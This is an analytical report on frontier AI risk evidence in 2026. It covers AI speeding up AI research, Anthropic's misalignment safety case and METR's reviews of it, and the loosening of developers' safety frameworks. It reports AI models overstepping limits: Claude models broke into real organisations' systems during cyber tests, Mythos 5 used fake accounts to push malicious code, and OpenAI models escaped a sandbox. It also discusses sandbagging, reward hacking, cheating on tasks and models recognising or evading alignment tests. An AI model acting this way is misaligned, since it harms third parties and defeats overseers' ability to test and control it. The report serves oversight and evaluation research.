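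That interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains, and not the choice of which models to include. Building an index also requires assuming how much harder some tasks are than others, which determines how much a higher score is worth. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions about difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

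Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. Unreleased models are evidence against that concern. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, someone could attribute the whole change to a single jump when Mythos appeared. The newer internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

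*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR was much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI. It judged that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. If progress had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Cotra says that METR's reasons for this judgement are among the redacted material. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that staff now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program.

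Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but METR and Anthropic use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the trend over a 19-month period, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest rate of progress Anthropic sustained before AI made much difference. If progress during part of the earlier period was faster than the overall trend, recent progress could have doubled by METR's measure without reaching Anthropic's threshold.

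### Faster researchers and faster progress

Some estimates of how much AI speeds up research concern how quickly people work, while others concern how quickly models improve. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, concerns how quickly people work.

| What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's own productivity, February 2026 survey | 2 times (median), with a range of 1.3 to 8 |
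| Speed of research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, from *My picture of the present in AI* | About 1.6 times |
| Speed-up of Anthropic's research, its private estimate in August 2026 | Just below 2 times |
| Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic staff's own speed, informal polls in October 2026 | About 12 times |

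Cotra shows how the last figure and the one above it could both be true, although they seem inconsistent. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to become twice as fast, methods would have to improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

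Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so if computing power stays fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work. Doubling the rate would then take four times as much work, and tripling it nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that researchers would need to be about ten times as fast.

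That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the match is weak confirmation. The polls counted emoji reactions in Slack, the company's chat system, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The range of four to nine would also shrink to about three to five if researchers' work counted for two-thirds of discovery instead of half.

Under the same assumptions, if staff had become twice as productive, methods would have improved about 1.4 times as fast and the models about 1.2 times as fast. An increase that small would have been hard to detect, so the February survey's median was compatible with Anthropic's impression that progress had been steady.

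### Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold

Anthropic changed its public position soon afterwards, while preparing to sell shares to the public. It first said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic added that it had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models.

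Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Still, anyone who read only the system card would have missed the more important news. Model reports are a poor source of information about this risk now that the threshold describes how fast the company is progressing.

The announcement also did not settle Anthropic's disagreement with METR over whether progress had already doubled, a point on which the August report and METR's review differed. Anthropic avoided that question by relying on its expectations. It is reasonable to act on a forecast, since a trend becomes clear only after several models have come out, but outsiders can't check the forecast unless Anthropic publishes what it expects to happen and when.

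METR can test released models without a company's cooperation, but these tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found from METR's tests of public models that the skills most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

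The steady index is the most useful of these measures because it tracks progress directly, as AECI does. The 88% figure measures how often AI works alone, not how fast the work goes. A programmer counts as involved whether they spend five minutes directing an AI or all day writing half the code. Anthropic also says AI writes most of its code, yet it reports a large speed-up, so the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to the pace of research.

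Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon's high score may well be right, but a model would also score above the trend at the start of an AI-driven acceleration. METR used internal data on training compute to rule out the equivalent explanation at Anthropic, and readers would need similar data to judge Google DeepMind's.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI's help in building its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). This is in tension with the October finding but doesn't quite contradict it. AI could be contributing a lot while the overall pace stays the same, if other kinds of progress are getting harder. The company may also have learned something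 new since then. The measured trend deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, but the remark is a good reason for Google DeepMind to publish an updated trend.

OpenAI's thresholds are harder to compare with Anthropic's. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "high" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. One way to reach the "critical" level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. A company that had doubled its pace would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but remain far below OpenAI's critical one.

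In August 2025, OpenAI published GPT-5's results on tests based on the company's own work. The tests checked whether the model could reproduce code changes that staff had made and diagnose problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. These tests are more realistic than most public programming puzzles, but they measure only the model's skill. To show whether AI was speeding up its research, OpenAI would also need to publish how quickly its models were improving, including unreleased ones.

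## What supports the claim that a model is unlikely to cause harm on its own?

The evidence for this claim is hard to interpret because it concerns what a model tends to do, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic has set out a detailed argument that its models pose little risk of this kind. METR agreed with the conclusions of the first two versions of this argument but disputed important steps in both. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same faults, but its pre-release checks had not shown that they could be this serious.

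### Ability and inclination

This claim is about harmful things a model might do that nobody asked for, such as sabotaging safety research or planting a flaw in a company's code, rather than misuse, where a person intends the harm. The developer can argue that the model isn't able to do such things or that it isn't inclined to.

A model's inclination to cause harm is harder to test than its ability to do so, partly because the worst behaviour may be rare. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one in 100,000 conversations. A test with 10,000 scenarios would have about a one in ten chance of catching it, but a million conversations with the public would produce about ten cases.

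Running more scenarios helps detect rare behaviour, but not much if the model can tell a test from real work. A model may behave differently in tests simply because it has learned what testers like to see, without any plan to deceive them. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

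### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is mainly about Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Its argument has eight claims, most of which fit into four steps:

1. The models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", so they probably couldn't do much harm without someone noticing. This depends on tests of what they can do.
2. The faults that Anthropic already knows about are unlikely to do much harm. This depends on how the models have behaved so far.
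3. The models are unlikely to have severe faults that nobody has found. This depends on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to make a model go wrong, a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and an *alignment assessment*, which is a set of tests of their behaviour.
4. If a model did attempt something catastrophic, Anthropic's protections would probably prevent the harm. This depends on evidence about monitoring, isolated computing environments and reviews of code changes.

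The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers and that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

In the third step, Anthropic separates *pervasive* faults, which affect a model's behaviour generally, from those that appear only in certain contexts. It considers a severe pervasive fault "very unlikely". For context-dependent faults, it claims only that the expected harm is low, which is sensible because testers may never try the context that triggers one.

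None of the four kinds of evidence about pervasive faults is enough by itself to show that such a fault is "very unlikely". Anthropic says that two of them support "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

Passing an alignment assessment is weaker evidence of a model's safety when a faulty model is more likely to pass. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has a 20% chance of a severe fault, judging from its training, and that the assessment would miss such a fault one time in five and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the fault falls to about 5%. But if a faulty model could recognise the tests and pass four times out of five, a clean result would only bring the chance down to about 17%.

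Anthropic lists this among the assessment's limitations, along with the possibility that models have more covert ability than the company believes, or that their abilities or inclinations change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is weak evidence about whether Claude might mislead people.

The first step has also become harder to support. Before Mythos 5's release, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. A very capable model might still be bad at concealing what it does, so general tests of ability can't show whether this step holds without separate evidence about concealment.

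### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed three versions of Anthropic's argument. The table compares the first two reviews, which used the same kind of ratings.

| | Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall conclusion | Agree | Agree |
| Routes from sabotage to catastrophe | Agree that all nine carry little risk | Agree on five, mostly agree on three |
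| Anthropic's general claims | Agree on one, mostly agree on two | Agree on three, uncertain about one |
| Main dispute | Whether the model could reason about bad aims without writing it down | Whether the model could hide bad aims from the tests |

The pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. Anthropic also claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the others.

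METR's main doubt was about the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. If a model has to write down a complicated plan to carry it out, people can read the plan. But METR thought a model might not need to write down a simple thought, such as recognizing that it is being tested. In theory, Opus 4 could therefore be doing a lot of what METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the tests revealing it. METR considered this unlikely, based on experience with previous models and on Opus 4's limited abilities.

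METR also disputed an argument about *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic thought a scheming model would gain little from sandbagging, because people give a model that seems weak less responsibility and so fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a model might want to mislead researchers about how fast abilities were growing while it waited for a better opportunity. METR's objection seems right to me, because such a general argument about what a schemer would want can't rule much out.

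Anthropic revised its report during METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of which are new.

By early 2026, Anthropic had changed the order of its argument. Its report on Opus 4.6 began with the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, rather than the model's unreliability on long tasks. Anthropic also said that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment. Last, it said the model had limited ability to reason invisibly or carry out complex long-term plans.

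METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals. Much of the evidence came from artificial scenarios, including *honeypots*, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. METR expected models to recognise these scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how that affected their behaviour. METR also inferred that there might be undiscovered misbehaviour, because other testing had found mild cases, such as cheating on tasks, that the alignment assessment had missed.

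METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had given little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey and made few testable predictions about long tasks. It also did not say how much or what kind of misbehaviour would have counted as a sign of dangerous goals.

One of Anthropic's tests measured how well a model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention when told to do so. Opus 4.6 did significantly better than earlier models, which Anthropic called concerning. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about Opus 4.6, but METR also thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained undiscovered mistakes.

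METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That record is useful evidence against frequent, visible trouble, but much weaker evidence about sabotage inside an AI company, where the opportunities differ and the damage might not show for months.

In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. This serious incident did not happen in public use, and Anthropic did not discover it until August, months after METR's review. METR's statement about public use was still correct, but how reassuring a lack of known incidents is depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

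METR published its third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. It covers the August 2026 argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In a review of this kind, reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning, but they are unlikely to find mistakes that Anthropic missed in the evidence.

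### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic now publishes figures on evaluation awareness. It examines a model's internal activity during automated behavioural tests, and another model scores how much recognising the test affected the first model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10, the level at which the recognition affects a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

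These figures don't show whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this effect. Recognising a test would matter much less if a model behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was being tested, which Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles.

Awareness of being tested could have only a small effect on the average rate of misbehaviour. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 1% of all transcripts, and only in those where awareness did not shape its choices, the rate in that group would be about 1.8%. But the average may be the wrong measure, because a scenario that offers a model the chance to do something catastrophic is likely to look more contrived than an ordinary programming task. If the model recognises nearly all such scenarios as tests, thousands of transcripts could contain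 almost no useful evidence about the situations that matter most. Anthropic could help by reporting results separately for each type of scenario, with and without signs of awareness.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part. A refusal is little evidence of whether the model would have sabotaged the work if it had agreed to do it.

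### GPT-5 and the other companies

METR took a different approach with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, testing the model's abilities itself and then looking for reasons to distrust the results. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. The review also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts METR couldn't check from outside, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

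This argument rested mainly on the model's limited abilities, with support from the model's written reasoning and the company's assurances. It is simpler than Anthropic's argument and has fewer steps to dispute, but it becomes less useful as models improve. METR said that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported tests related to scheming. Google's separate paper on stealth and situational awareness describes tests of the skills a model would need to act covertly, so it is mostly relevant to the first step of Anthropic's argument. Poor performance on such tests can support the claim that a model couldn't carry out sabotage undetected, but it doesn't show that a more capable successor would not attempt it.

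METR's risk report for February and March 2026 allows a better comparison because it covered the AI agents used inside four companies during the same month. It assessed the risk of a *rogue deployment*, in which agents operate without their company's permission. The assessment ended on 16 March, before most of the incidents that came to light that summer.

### Attacks on real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth.

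All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
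| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually accepted that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic judged these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. If so, the main remedy was to fix the test environments.

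The UK AI Security Institute's incident was harder to explain this way because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, with its cyber filters off, took the other two. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

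Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%. Anthropic's first search had found only six such runs among 141,006. The two figures cover very different collections of tests, but they show how an average over many tests can hide a high rate of misbehaviour in one situation.

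### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment faults in addition to the operational failure: motivated reasoning about whether the internet was real, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic published a fuller investigation and withdrew its earlier explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

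The investigators showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so after only about 1% of its actions. The investigators asked the copies directly, but nobody had asked Mythos 5, which probably explains part of the gap. But in 72% of cases Mythos 5 had described the results as part of the simulation, so it had not simply ignored the question.

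A second experiment is stronger evidence against the July explanation that Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation. The investigators reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence. If the belief had been driving its behaviour, that share should have changed too. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from publishing the software by that route.

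Reminders about the limits of the task soon lost much of their effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

The investigation shows that Mythos 5's stated belief was a poor guide to what it would do, which weakens any safety argument that relies on reading a model's reasoning, including part of METR's assessment of GPT-5. It does not prove that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems and lied about it. Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity found only weak evidence of a mismatch between that activity and what the model said, and the edited transcripts may not have reproduced the original conditions well.

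In these incidents, Mythos 5 behaved badly while describing the real world as a test. This differs from the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. A developer therefore needs to know how a model behaves when it mistakes the real world for a test, as well as when it mistakes a test for the real world.

### What earlier reports had said

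Anthropic had disclosed milder examples of both faults. It reported that Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical, and that Mythos Preview recklessly searched for user credentials. The Mythos 5 system card also included the UK AI Security Institute's finding on safety research tasks, though Simula thought Anthropic had played it down. A careful reader could have known that these models sometimes took harmful shortcuts, but not that one would spend hours attacking outside organisations.

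Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated and real and had no intended solution within its limits. Anthropic has since added such a test but expects other gaps remain.

Training may be part of the cause. Some training tasks allow a model to earn its reward by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. After Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, the model was willing in simulations to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations. Anthropic's production models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. But when Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various faults and admitted that some flawed tasks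 still get through.

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. METR had raised the same concern in its review of the pilot report. These problems make Anthropic's training weaker evidence against severe hidden faults, although Anthropic says it overhauled the system in response.

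Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models improved because they were trained better or because they recognized the test. Better training would make the models safer in real use, but recognizing the test might improve only their test results. A fall from 80% to 30% is compatible with either explanation, or both.

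### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk report raising its misalignment rating came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web. By then Anthropic had disclosed the first three incidents but had not publicly called the models' behaviour an alignment failure, and it withdrew its July explanation almost four weeks later. The rating therefore came before much of the best evidence about how serious the incidents were.

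That evidence most weakens the second step of Anthropic's argument, that known faults are unlikely to do much harm. Anthropic already knew that its models could reason in a biased way and act recklessly, but it said in September that the incidents had changed its view of "how severe the consequences of these known alignment failure modes can be".

This evidence weakens the fourth step less, because the models were running without the protections that Anthropic puts around its released products. Anthropic's tests suggest that its newer monitoring would catch much, but not all, of this behaviour.

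The incidents weaken one support for the third step, the alignment assessment. It gave Anthropic no warning of a serious fault that the models were not trying to hide, so a clean result is less reassuring about faults that a model would try to hide. The incidents are not direct evidence against the step itself, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked together or tried to evade oversight.

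## Have developers' safety frameworks become stricter or looser?

Safety frameworks have mostly become looser. When developers revised existing commitments, they weakened far more of them than they strengthened. Anthropic now has to explain its reasoning about risk in much more detail than it did in 2023, but it has given up tests and margins it used to set in advance. Google DeepMind and xAI have each removed a number that outsiders could have compared with a result.

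### Counting the changes

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Five had published only one version. The other seven were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven and traced 710 commitments through them.

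A commitment here is any statement of what the developer must, will or may do. A change to a commitment is *material* if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result. Rewording alone doesn't count. Zhu recorded whether the new version strengthened, weakened or removed the old commitment, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and listed new commitments separately.

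Zhu then checked whether readers could learn about each change from only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. For example, Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions may become less frequent. Zhu calls such a change "partly announced". Zhu would have called it "announced" if Microsoft had said the discussions may become less frequent, and "silent" if Microsoft had not mentioned the schedule.

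Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. The table shows each revision, and the two measures of silence are explained below it.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
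| OpenAI 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account | no account |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account | no account |
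| xAI August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account | no account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account | no account |

The strict rate treats partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its safety framework when it replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026. In its account of the changes, it announced 28, partly announced 31 and left out 27. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) is 67%, and the share left out entirely (the lenient rate) is 31%. The account was more than 14,000 words long, and in it Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its promises. But Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need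 stronger safeguards.

Developers published accounts of what changed in eight revisions of their frameworks. Those accounts omitted 64% of material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. On the strict reading, they omitted 70% of the changes that weakened a framework and 52% of those that strengthened one.

Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to make the changes easier to find, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Longer accounts did not necessarily help. The most complete kind of account is a *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five smaller revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

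### What the count leaves out

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting all of them as strengthenings would lower the share of changes that weakened something to about 48%. The 75% figure is the better measure of whether developers kept their earlier promises, but it is a poor measure of whether the frameworks as a whole became stricter or looser, since a new commitment can matter more than several old ones.

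The count also gives every commitment the same weight, which makes Meta's revision hard to interpret. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57, so by this measure it is an exception to the general loosening. But one of the weakened commitments was its rule for high-risk models, which changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta stated this change plainly in its changelog and now requires strong evidence that the protections can withstand attack, but the change probably still matters more than most of the additions.

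Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, which strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, is a clearer exception. The company fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the weakenings in its changelog. The remaining exception, xAI's December 2025 revision, made only four changes to existing commitments.

Zhu wrote the coding rules and was the only person who coded the data. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Claude models did the later checks. Language models can apply written rules consistently, but they may all misread a passage in the same way. Anthropic's models might also judge Anthropic's framework leniently, but they don't seem to have done so, since 56 of the 60 changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 were coded as weakened.

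Some results changed much more than others during the checks. The share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75%, and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu decided that many supposedly silent changes were partly announced. Two other Claude models later coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced them.

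This uncertainty affects the claim that developers are quieter about weakenings. On the lenient reading, developers did not mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They were about as likely to mention either kind of change, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings. The people who write a changelog may be more interested in the new rules they have worked on.

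### What Anthropic has to show

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to use tests that it specified in advance and its board approved. The policy also required it to devote 1% of compute to elicitation and allow a sixfold buffer between its current models and the dangerous level. These requirements may have been badly chosen, but a reviewer with access to Anthropic's records could have checked whether the company met them.

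Anthropic dropped all three in October 2024. Instead, it would make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, try as hard to elicit dangerous abilities as a likely attacker would, and estimate informally how much further progress would change the results. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic also said the science was not good enough to predict how much of a buffer was needed.

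That last reason is fairly convincing, because Anthropic had already found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. It had also finished one round of testing three days late. Neither lapse seems serious, but Anthropic could identify them because the policy was specific. It would be much harder to show that the company's affirmative case was slightly too weak.

The first policy also committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release if it could not keep up with its safety requirements. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training until version 3.0, when it dropped the promise and disclosed the change.

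Version 3.0 also replaced a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The company had promised to make an affirmative case about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it adopted a higher threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

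Readers could have understood Anthropic's policy as referring to a doubling of researchers' productivity, which the median respondent to Anthropic's February survey said had already happened. In an April update, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve, which is much harder. Anthropic said the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy.

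Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) defines this doubling more carefully. If more computing power and better methods together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a doubled rate would bring two normal years' gain in one year, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic must use an earlier period spanning at least three generations of models for comparison. It would also cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

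Under this version, Anthropic also would not count it as a doubling if AI made research much faster but new ideas became so much harder to find that overall progress stayed level, because it sees no strong reason to expect further acceleration in that case. The reasoning is sensible, but it means that AI could do a great deal of the research without triggering this part of the rule. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

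The threshold for novel weapons became looser in one respect and stricter in another. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model has had to be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project needs, which loosens the threshold. But the weapon now need only be about as damaging as COVID-19, which tightens it.

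Anthropic now also describes the kind of team it has in mind, one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that, without a model's help, would need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This describes the danger much more clearly than before, but Anthropic does not say what test result would show that a model could provide that help.

Anthropic's policy has become more demanding mainly through risk reports. For each danger, the company has to describe how harm could happen, the evidence about its models, the protections and how well they work. It also has to estimate the remaining risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and say where its practices differed from those in the previous report. This last requirement covers failures such as the missing filters on contractors' conversations. Since July, the company has also had to disclose the existence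 of each redaction.

Anthropic has loosened one internal check. In version 3.0 of its framework, it promised all regular-clearance staff the unredacted report, but in version 3.4 it promises that report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Those reasons are understandable, but fewer employees can now notice when a published report leaves out something important.

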